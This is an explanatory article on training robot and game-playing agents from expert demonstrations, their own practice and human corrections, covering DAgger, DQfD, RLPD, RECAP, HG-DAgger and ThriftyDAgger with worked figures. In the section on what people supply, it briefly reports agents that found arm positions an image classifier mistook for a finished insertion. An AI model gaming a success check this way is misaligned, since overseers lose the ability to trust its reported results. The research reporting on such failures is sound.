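# Combining Expert Demonstrations with an Agent's Own Exploration under Human Supervision

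## Why is neither copying an expert nor trial and error enough?

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. Researchers train agents in two main ways. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert's performance of the task. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions and learns from a score which ones work. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents both as alternatives to writing a controller by hand, which engineers can rarely do well. A person usually provides the guidance in both methods. Much recent work combines them because each partly makes up for a weakness in the other.

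In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set up a task in which a real robot arm learns to push a plug into a socket. The agent is the program that controls the arm. At each step it observes images from two wrist cameras and readings of the arm's position, speed and contact forces. Its action is a small shift or turn of the gripper, at most about a centimetre. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the plug in the gripper some 15 cm from the socket and ends when the plug is fully in, or after 300 steps. Reward is the score the agent learns from. Here a person gives a reward of one for a success and zero for anything else. Exploration means taking actions that the agent has no reason yet to prefer, to find out where they lead.

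### Copying, and how small errors grow

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation, and it needs no reward and no practice. An expert steers the arm through the task several times, and each demonstration provides many pairs of what the arm observed and what the expert did. Training then adjusts the network until its predicted actions match the expert's as closely as possible on average. For the arm, the error is the squared distance between the predicted motion and the expert's. When the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, training instead penalises it for giving the expert's choice a low probability.

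Cloning an expert's behavior works well enough that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on it, as Park and Levine (2026) point out in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a comparison in which policies trained on human demonstrations solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. However, when Liu and colleagues cloned a policy from 20 demonstrations for the plug task, it succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. On their other tasks, cloning succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts at hanging up a clothes hanger, 5 of 50 with a USB connector, and none with a spoon. In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) cloned a policy for pressing a flexible clip into its housing on real hardware. It succeeded about 80% of the time when the housing was fixed, and about 40% when the housing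 moved by a few centimetres between episodes.

The usual explanation is compounding error. Suppose the cloned policy brings the plug down two millimetres too far to the left. The plug catches on the rim and tilts, and the cameras now show an image that rarely appears in the demonstrations, because the expert did not catch the rim. The policy's next action is therefore likely to be poor, and to lead to an image even less like those in the demonstrations.

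Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would reach. Write J for the expected total cost of an episode. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives the quadratic growth in expected loss. If a policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the reward for that step and all later ones, T−t+1 steps in total. Multiplying that loss by its probability and summing over t gives the expected loss, which grows with the square of T when ε is small.

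With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is every step of the episode, so it guarantees nothing. The sum itself is lower, at about 37 lost steps. A policy that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. The expected loss is about 11 steps in a 50-step episode, and about 206 in the 300 steps that the plug task allows. The error can be worse when actions are continuous, as a robot arm's are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems on which it grows exponentially with episode length, up to a ceiling.

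More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to copy a human player's steering in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Extra laps by the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. In a second game, a policy trained to copy an expert kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data held no example of what to do right next to one.

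An agent that only copies an expert also tends to perform no better than the expert. In Vecerik and colleagues' clip insertion task, a policy cloned from demonstrations took about 7.6 seconds per insertion, close to the demonstrator's 7.3. An agent that started from the same demonstrations and then practised got down to 3.2 seconds.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

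The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the learner make its mistakes and then asks the expert about them:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The current policy runs for an episode or more, and the system records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there. For a plug tilted against the rim, the label might be "lift slightly and move right".
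4. The new pairs join all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Training produces a new policy from the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can choose some of the actions so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

The corresponding bound is

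J(DAgger) ≤ J(expert) + uεT, plus a constant,

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the extra cost is 1, against 100 for cloning. If a bump against the rim takes the expert five steps to undo, it is 5. If the plug drops out of the gripper and nobody can retrieve it, u approaches T and the advantage is gone. So the familiar summary, εT² for cloning and εT for DAgger, assumes a task in which mistakes are cheap to repair. The two values of ε are also different things. DAgger's is the error over situations the learner itself reaches, which are messier than the expert's and probably harder to fit. Later analyses revise both bounds, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that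 in the worst case querying the expert gains nothing over cloning.

With DAgger adding one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the racing track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error.

Compounding error may explain only part of why cloning fails. Park and Levine built simulated tasks with scripted demonstrations that resemble human ones. Even with unlimited fresh data, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Compounding error could account for this, since fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error. But a policy that decided at every step, using an observation up to nine steps old, also did well. Park and Levine also suspect that human motion follows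 a plan the current observation does not reveal, so a policy that sees only the present cannot reproduce it. When they made the scripted expert replan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close. Both causes seem to contribute, and DAgger addresses compounding error more directly than it addresses hidden plans.

### Trial and error, and why reward may never arrive

In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own data, so it doesn't need the expert's data to cover every situation, but it has difficulty getting started. In the plug task, the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero until the plug is fully inserted.

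If the arm had only six possible moves (left, right, forward, back, up, down) and insertion needed ten particular moves in a row, random choice would produce that sequence about once in 6¹⁰, or 60 million, tries. At five moves a second, the first success would take nearly four years on average. A sequence of twenty moves would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ tries, or more than 400 million years. Every episode before the first success scores zero, so the scores give no information about which failures came close.

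The count overstates the difficulty for a real arm, because many paths lead to a socket, the arm can undo a wrong move, and engineers usually restrict the workspace. Liu and colleagues allowed only 3 cm of sideways travel in each direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) reports that a robot learned to insert a USB connector from sparse reward by trial and error alone, though this took about twice as long as learning with demonstrations. Tasks that restrict movement less are harder to learn this way. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on a shelf, with all nine joints free to move. An algorithm that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations never found the reward.

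One option is to reward the arm for getting nearer to the socket. This requires designing a second, denser reward by hand, and in the USB experiments the denser reward made full insertion harder to learn, possibly because it created competing goals. The other option is to use expert demonstrations. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) used them to help a block-stacking agent get past the random phase, so that it received some reward early in training.

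Providing demonstrations at the start is not always enough either. Liu and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner 20 demonstrations of the plug task, but after eight minutes of practice without further help it succeeded in 0 of 50 attempts. When a person could take over during practice, following the HIL-SERL method of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner succeeded in all 50 attempts after the same eight minutes. Automatic takeovers, which software computed from a single demonstration, produced the same score in the same time. Eight minutes is a short trial, and the plug and socket always started in the same place. The learner without takeovers had already reached 20 of 50 on the USB task by then, so it might have learned the plug task too with more practice. The comparison does show a large difference in learning speed,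 which matters a good deal on physical robots.

### What people can supply, and what it costs them

Demonstrations and takeovers are two of several ways in which a person can help.

| Input | What the person does | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task, by remote control or by guiding the arm by hand | Expert actions in situations the expert reaches |
| Correction | Takes over a running agent for a stretch, then hands back control | Expert actions in situations the agent got into |
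| Label on request | States the right action for a given situation | One expert action per question |
| Preference | Picks the better of two clips of behaviour | One comparison |
| Outcome label | Judges a finished attempt | Success or failure, once per episode |
| Physical reset | Puts the plug and the arm back | Another attempt |
| Watching | Supervises the run, ready to step in | Protection from damage, and timely corrections |

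Demonstrations take time and some physical effort. Vecerik and colleagues recorded 20 to 30 successful insertions and as many deliberate failures in under half an hour, steering the arm with a six-axis mouse. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses the length of a demonstration as its objective measure of effort, because hesitation and fiddly alignment both make it longer. Guiding an arm by hand is more strenuous. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who gave corrective demonstrations this way rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average on a standard workload questionnaire, against 3.8 for people who answered preference questions. The study found no sign that the questions were more mentally taxing, though it compared two separate groups of only twelve. But the questions provide less information, since a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, while a demonstration specifies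 an action at every step.

DAgger requires supervisors to label a great many situations. A single lap of the kart track produced about 1,000, and a full-length plug episode would produce 300, each needing a motion in six dimensions. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) argues that supervisors also mislabel, because they find it hard to give the right control for a robot they aren't driving. Its experiments suggest that plain demonstrations may work about as well as DAgger, given enough data and an expressive model such as a deep network.

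A person making corrections avoids this guesswork because they hold the controls and see the effect of each move. *Res-HIL* (2026) measures the human effort this takes as the share of interaction time under human control. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated arm and controlled it for roughly 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps (20%). Their corrections were further from optimal than ordinary demonstrations, so calling them "expert actions" overstates their quality.

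That share excludes the time a person spends watching. Someone who steers for a fifth of an hour-long session is still occupied for the whole hour. Liu and colleagues give fatigue, uneven reaction times and labour cost as their reasons for automating the takeovers.

A person can label an outcome in a second if they can see it. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) relies on human judgement because the fixed camera may not show that a plug is not fully inserted, while an operator beside the robot can tell. Resets are tedious, and a person has to do them when no mechanism can put the parts back. In the 2018 experiments, 20 minutes of actual robot practice took between an hour and a half and two and a half hours, mostly because of resets and pauses for training.

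People use these channels to steer what an agent learns to do, which is alignment in a modest sense. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the word this way: it tests whether a robot that explains what it is unsure of gets corrective demonstrations from which it can learn a better-aligned reward. This steering is limited to what people show, notice or can judge. Vecerik and colleagues replaced the human judge with an image classifier, and their agents sometimes found positions that the classifier mistook for a finished insertion. The team had to train a second classifier and give a reward only when both agreed.

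## How can one training run learn from both demonstrations and its own attempts?

The simplest method trains the agent to copy the expert, then lets it practise. Other methods keep using the demonstrations during practice, either as training data or to guide what the agent tries, and in some the expert and the agent take turns acting. The expert is usually imperfect, and all of these methods have to account for that. Even a mediocre expert helps a great deal while the agent knows nothing. Later, the same influence can hold the agent near the expert's level, so a good method also needs a way to reduce that influence over time.

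### Cloning first, practising afterwards

Developers of robots and language models commonly start reinforcement learning from a policy cloned from demonstrations. This approach depends on the policy succeeding sometimes. If it never does, its own attempts may earn no more reward than random exploration.

A cloned policy can also be a poor starting point because it may never try actions that are missing from the demonstrations. Suppose that when the plug is tilted against the rim, the expert lifts it 90% of the time and twists it 10% of the time, and the demonstrations show this situation five times. The chance that none of the five includes a twist is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If none does, cloning gives twisting a probability of zero, and the agent never tries it during practice, even if it is the better move. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) construct a pair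 of tasks and prove that, with too few demonstrations, the cloned policy leaves out a necessary action at least half the time, and no amount of practice with that policy makes up for it.

Adding some randomness everywhere would bring the missing actions back, but it would also spoil the agent's behaviour in situations where the demonstrations leave no doubt. Posterior behavioural cloning, the method that Wagenmaker and colleagues propose, adds randomness mainly where data is thin. Suppose the demonstrations visit a situation n times, the expert chooses action a in n_a of those visits, and A actions are possible. Ordinary cloning gives action a the probability n_a/n. The new method blends this with

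(n_a + 1) / (n + A),

which averages over all the expert behaviours that could have produced the data. With four possible actions and five visits that all show a lift, the formula gives lifting 67% and each other action 11%. After 500 such visits, lifting gets 99.4% and each other action 0.2%. The blended policy keeps cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor.

A robot's cameras hardly ever record exactly the same image twice, so counting visits doesn't work there. The practical version estimates the uncertainty in another way:

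1. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the expert's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree in each situation.
3. Clone the expert as usual, but add random noise to each demonstrated action, scaled to that disagreement.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, policies trained with ordinary cloning and the new method started with similar success rates, 22.2% and 23.5%. After 2,000 practice attempts per task, their success rates were 36.3% and 63.4%, respectively. Wagenmaker and colleagues also gave a real robot arm ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary policy improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the new one from 7 to 13.

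These gains come from best-of-N sampling, which uses practice only to learn which actions tend to succeed. The robot then draws several candidate actions from the pretrained policy and takes the one with the highest predicted value, so a policy that proposes a wider range of actions suits this procedure. On a simulated lifting task, practice data from the ordinary policy worked as well as data from the new one (82.7% against 81.3%) when the new policy supplied the final candidates. The benefit there came from the wider choice of actions, and better exploration contributed little. The new policy also helped a method that retrains the policy network itself, which needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success on a peg task when it started from that policy.

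A second weakness of cloning first is that the policy may forget the behaviour it copied if it then trains only on reward, as Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*. One remedy is to keep the demonstrations in the training data.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Some reinforcement-learning methods can learn from actions that someone else chose. The best known, Q-learning, trains a critic, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Any recorded step can be a training example if it includes the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. A replay buffer stores the agent's own steps, and an engineer can add demonstrations to it.

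Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, explain why this alone is not enough. The critic's training target for each step is the reward plus the value of the best next action. But the expert took only one action in each situation, so the values of all the others are arbitrary outputs of the network. Taking the best of them selects the largest arbitrary number, and training then spreads it to earlier steps. Their algorithm, DQfD, includes a term that holds the untried actions down. It minimises

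J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q).

- **J_DQ** = (r + γ Q′(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))² is the ordinary Q-learning error. Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation and a* the action that Q rates highest there. The factor γ = 0.99 discounts later rewards, and Q′ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target steady.
- **J_n** is the same kind of error over ten steps instead of one. It carries a reward at the end of a demonstration back to the earlier steps more quickly.
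- **J_E** = max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E) is the imitation term. The expert's action is a_E, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other.
- **J_L2** penalises large network weights, to limit overfitting to a small set of demonstrations.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 1, and λ₃ is 10⁻⁵. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 2.0 to the expert's move and 1.5 to another move. Adding the margin of 0.8 raises the second value to 2.3, so the imitation loss is 0.3, and training pushes the two values apart until the expert's move is ahead by at least 0.8.

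DQfD first makes 750,000 updates on demonstrations alone. Then it starts to play and adds its own steps to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The imitation term applies only to demonstrated steps. The algorithm samples steps with large prediction errors more often and gives demonstrations extra priority, so the proportion of expert data adjusts automatically. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, two Atari games with very rare rewards, that proportion rose during training.

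Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve episodes of human play for each. Over the first million steps, it outscored the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the human's best episode in 14 games.

However, the learner without demonstrations had the higher final average score in 22 of the 42 games. The difference was often small, but in *Video Pinball* that learner averaged 101,340 points and DQfD 19,123. Demonstrations made the most lasting difference in games where an agent is unlikely to find a reward by chance. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQfD averaged 4,638 points and the other learner 0.1.

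The imitation term probably contributes to this ceiling, because it pushes the expert's action to the top of the ranking throughout training, regardless of the rewards. The 2017 block-stacking study, *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, partly addresses this by applying its imitation loss only where the critic values the demonstrated action above the agent's own. This fix depends on the critic, which is least reliable early in training.

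*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reuses DQfD's loss, and *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version for tasks with many possible actions. The original loss penalises only the highest-scoring rival to the expert's action in each situation, while the stricter version penalises every rival that comes within the margin. The stricter version did considerably better on many block-building tasks with sparse rewards.

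### Half of every batch from each source

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, drop both the imitation term and the pretraining. Their algorithm is RLPD, short for reinforcement learning with prior data:

1. Put the demonstrations or other earlier data, with their rewards, in one buffer and start a second buffer empty.
2. Let the agent act, and store each of its steps in the second buffer.
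3. Draw a training batch with half its steps from each buffer.
4. Update the critics on this batch, then shift the policy towards actions that the critics rate highly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, often several times, before the agent acts again.

Here, the critics learn from the demonstrations which actions lead to reward, and the policy is trained to choose actions the critics score highly. The policy therefore doesn't have to resemble the expert, and the earlier data can be poor as long as it includes rewards.

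The fixed split matters most when there is a lot of earlier data. If a single buffer started with a million steps of mediocre behaviour, the agent's own experience would make up only about 1% of each batch after its first 10,000 steps. When Ball and colleagues filled a single buffer with mediocre data on simulated walking, the agent gained an early lead but then struggled to keep improving. Half-and-half sampling kept the early gain without lowering the final result. The exact ratio mattered less. Taking only a quarter of each batch from earlier data slightly improved the final score on one walking task, but made learning slower and more erratic on tasks with sparse rewards.

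RLPD also has to deal with arbitrary values for untried actions. It limits them with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic network so that its output cannot exceed a bound set by the weights of the last layer. The agent can still test untried actions that look promising. With only 22 human demonstrations, RLPD outperformed earlier methods on simulated hand-manipulation tasks. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of these tasks.

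*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD because it learns efficiently, can use previously collected data and is simple to build on. Dong and colleagues object that RLPD uses demonstrations only indirectly. The policy doesn't benefit from the expert's actions until the critics have learned to assign those actions high values.

### Demonstrations as a guide to what to try

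Dong and colleagues let the demonstrations shape only the random part of the agent's behaviour. Policies for continuous control often pick a preferred motion and add random noise to it. In data-guided noise, reinforcement learning sets the preferred motion μ(s), and the demonstrations set the size and direction of the noise Σ(s):

a ~ N(μ(s), Σ(s)).

Every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, training refits Σ to make the expert's actions as likely as possible around the current μ. If the expert lifts the plug when the policy would keep it level, the noise stretches vertically, and the agent tries both upward and downward moves more often because the noise is symmetrical. Where the policy already agrees with the expert, the noise shrinks.

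If the agent found a better way than the expert's, it would get large noise where it had improved. The method therefore gradually reduces the noise, or switches it off once half of the last ten training episodes have succeeded.

Adding data-guided noise to RLPD matched or improved its performance on all seven simulated tasks, and roughly doubled it on the hardest hand task, moving a ball. Each result comes from only three runs. A comparison method that kept an imitation loss throughout training did worse, and it swung between progress and complete failure while learning to open a door. The noise has to depend on the situation, since the agent did worse than plain RLPD on two tasks when the noise was the same everywhere.

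Data-guided noise needs to know what the expert did. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, need only some of the situations the expert passed through. In their experiments the recordings contain every fifth situation and no actions at all. They train a set of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on these recordings. The autoencoders rebuild familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error L measures how unlike the expert's a situation is. The agent earns an exploration bonus that is highest when L is below a lower threshold L_min and zero when it is above an upper one, L_max. In between, the bonus falls off as

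exp(−s (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)),

where s sets how steeply. A weight β₀ exp(−λt) shrinks the bonus as training step t increases. This decay matters because an agent could otherwise collect the bonus by lingering in places the expert merely passed through.

Malomgré and Simoens tested the bonus on five simulated bodies that learn to swim, hop or run, with between one and ten demonstrations each. With a strong expert, the bonus improved on reward alone for the swimmer, the two-legged walker and the four-legged ant. With imperfect experts, the agent outperformed its expert on every body. For the running half-cheetah, where they deliberately used a very poor expert, the results were no better than learning from reward alone, though they were steadier. This kind of guidance seems to do little harm when the expert is bad, but it also adds little where the ordinary reward already leads the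 agent in the right direction.

### Taking turns at the controls

The expert can also act during training. Earlier methods let the expert play the opening part of each episode, or a share of the steps that shrank on a fixed schedule. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, make the expert's share a number that training adjusts along with the policy:

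1. Divide each episode into blocks of 100 steps.
2. At the start of each block, let the expert act with probability λ, and the learner otherwise.
3. On the learner's blocks, train the policy on reward. On the expert's blocks, train it to imitate the expert, with a small weight.
4. Raise λ if the expert's blocks earn enough more than the learner's, and lower it if they do not.
5. When λ reaches zero, continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

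The rule in step 4 follows from asking how the expected total reward J changes with λ:

∂J/∂λ = Σ_j Γʲ E[a_E(s_j) − a_A(s_j)].

Here a_E(s_j) is the advantage of letting the expert play block j from situation s_j, meaning the expected reward above average, and a_A(s_j) is the same for the learner. Γ is the discount per block. Because the draw doesn't depend on the situation, the expert and the learner start their blocks from the same mix of situations, much as in a randomised trial. Long blocks make the difference between expert and learner visible, since the outcome of a single action depends mostly on what happens next.

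Under this rule, λ stops changing once the learner equals the expert, because the difference between them is zero. Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, c_E σ λ, from the objective, where σ is the spread of the block results and c_E is 0.3. With the penalty, λ falls unless the expert is clearly better than the learner. When they removed it, λ stayed above zero on 13 of 25 control tasks, and performance stuck at the expert's level. Too large a penalty is also harmful, because it removes the expert before the learner has learned much from it.

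On 34 simulated tasks, with experts that typically earned 60 to 70% of the best achievable return, the method averaged 0.958 of the best method's score on each task. Learning without an expert averaged 0.665, and cloning the expert first averaged 0.834. Three fixed schedules for withdrawing the expert averaged between 0.823 and 0.860, and none suited every task. The method also withdrew better experts more slowly. On a pole-balancing task, the expert's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the expert planned with an exact physics model, and after 2.2 million when its model was badly wrong.

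In one test, the task was to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The expert never succeeded, because it planned as if the ice were not slippery and passed too close to the holes. The learner kept the expert's general route but learned to stay farther from the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts. An agent trained without an expert never left the start.

These experts were all planners, controllers or previously trained policies rather than people, so software could query them millions of times in parallel simulations. A human expert would have to take over at randomly chosen times, including in situations the learner could already handle.

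### Labelling actions as better or worse than usual

RECAP, the method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses in Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections at a much larger scale. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Its developers had already trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A network of this type does not give a simple probability for each motion, which makes many standard reinforcement-learning updates hard to apply. RECAP avoids the problem by turning reinforcement learning into labelled imitation:

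1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. A person marks each finished attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict from the current images how many steps remain before success.
4. Use these predictions to mark every action in the data as better than usual or not.
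5. Train the policy on all the data, with this mark as an extra input.
6. When the robot works, always set the mark to "better". Repeat from step 2 if necessary.

Step 3 is based on a reward of −1 for each time step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one. In a successful attempt, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of time steps left, while failed attempts get a very low value. Amin and colleagues use the length of the longest episode to rescale these values to lie between −1 and 0, and divide that range into 201 bins. The network predicts a probability for each bin, and training compares the prediction with what happened in the recorded attempt.

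The mark depends on the action's advantage, which the method calculates over the next 50 steps, about one second:

A = (reward over 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose, before rescaling, that the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 900 after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, since the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the later prediction is 980, the advantage is −30. The policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" when the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. About 40% of the robot's attempts usually exceed the threshold. Corrections always count as positive.

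After the first fine-tuning, a clumsy stretch of an expert's demonstration can be marked negative, just like a clumsy stretch of the robot's own work. The policy learns from both good and clumsy stretches, but when the robot runs, it is prompted only for the better kind of behaviour. Failed attempts also stay in the training data, whereas a method that copies only good examples would discard or nearly ignore them.

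Amin and colleagues collected the following data for each task:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round |

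For the boxes, the main text describes the 600 as autonomous trials, while the appendix calls them demonstrations.

The most informative baseline is the same model after step 1, fine-tuned on demonstrations but with no practice. Compared with this baseline, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight.

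In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which the baseline often failed. After two rounds, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. It is unclear how much practice alone achieved, because Amin and colleagues present this as learning without any interventions, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment.

The main comparison also mixes two effects, because the final model had both a better training method and hundreds of extra attempts that the baseline lacked. No baseline received the same amount of extra human demonstration. On the T-shirts and shorts task, however, Amin and colleagues gave two other reinforcement-learning methods the same robot data, and both struggled to improve on the baseline, which supports the labelling method itself for at least that task. On the hardest tasks, where the gains were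 largest, no comparison separates the contribution of the corrections from that of the robot's own attempts.

RECAP explores very little. It relies on chance variation in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions, so it needs a starting policy that already acts sensibly. People still have to label the outcomes and reset the scene. Marking every correction as positive assumes that operators always correct well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections may vary in quality and do little to improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because operators found it hard to provide any as the robot approached the speed of the people who had trained it.

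## When should the expert step in, and who decides?

RECAP's operators watched the robots and took over when they saw a mistake. A gating rule determines when control passes between agent and expert. In human gating, a person watches and decides. In agent gating, software monitors the attempt and calls a person when it predicts trouble. With active querying, the agent finishes its attempt and then requests a demonstration of something it finds hard. These arrangements make very different demands on people's attention, and none catches every mistake.

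### A person watches and takes over

In DAgger's original form, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the expert's action or the learner's goes to the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this spoils the expert's labels. A driver whose steering only sometimes moves the car experiences something like a delay, and may start to overcorrect. HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the person uninterrupted control:

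g(x) = 1 if situation x is outside the permitted set P, and 0 otherwise;

action = the expert's if g(x) = 1, the learner's if g(x) = 0.

P contains the situations that the person considers safe, so it exists only in their judgement. The system records expert actions only while g = 1, and retrains the policy on all the data after each round.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same cloned policy and collected about 2,000 more expert actions in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the road test was too short to prove much. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster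 and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner did more of the driving.

Human gating requires the person's attention for the whole session, as well as quick reactions. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where an expert cannot recognise danger and respond in time.

Software could share the monitoring by learning from when the person takes over. The learner in HG-DAgger is an ensemble of networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their proposed actions differ. The system logs the doubt each time the person takes over, then averages the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when started above this threshold as when started below it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but software could also use it to decide when to call the expert.

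### The system calls for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start from a formula for the burden on the supervisor:

B = C × (L + I).

C is the number of times per episode that control passes to the person, I is the number of actions they take each time, and L is the burden of each switch, measured in time steps. L is large for someone who has to put down other work and find out what the robot is doing. For that person, a few long interventions are less of a burden than many short ones.

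ThriftyDAgger calls the person when

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, a) > β_h.

Novelty is again the disagreement within an ensemble. Risk is one minus a critic's estimate of the chance that the current policy will reach the goal, with later success counting for less. The risk test is for bottlenecks, which are familiar situations that leave little room for error. For example, when a ring is just above the peg it must slide over, the networks may all agree on an action and still miss. Control returns to the robot once its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth.

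The operator only has to set a budget for switches. If it is 1% of steps, the thresholds δ_h and β_h are the 99th percentiles of novelty and risk over the situations the robot has visited. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so each rate was roughly within the budget, but the total was almost twice the budget.

After training on this task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. HG-DAgger's succeeded in 57, and a policy cloned from a similar amount of expert data in 24. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49, so both seem to matter.

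However, the person took more actions per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger (43.6) than with HG-DAgger (20.3), which may account for some of the difference in success. The person stepped in less often with ThriftyDAgger, 0.88 times against 1.49. With these averages, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch takes more than about 38 time steps. But the burden formula doesn't count time spent watching the robot, which HG-DAgger requires throughout. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, people also had time to play a card-matching game between requests for help.

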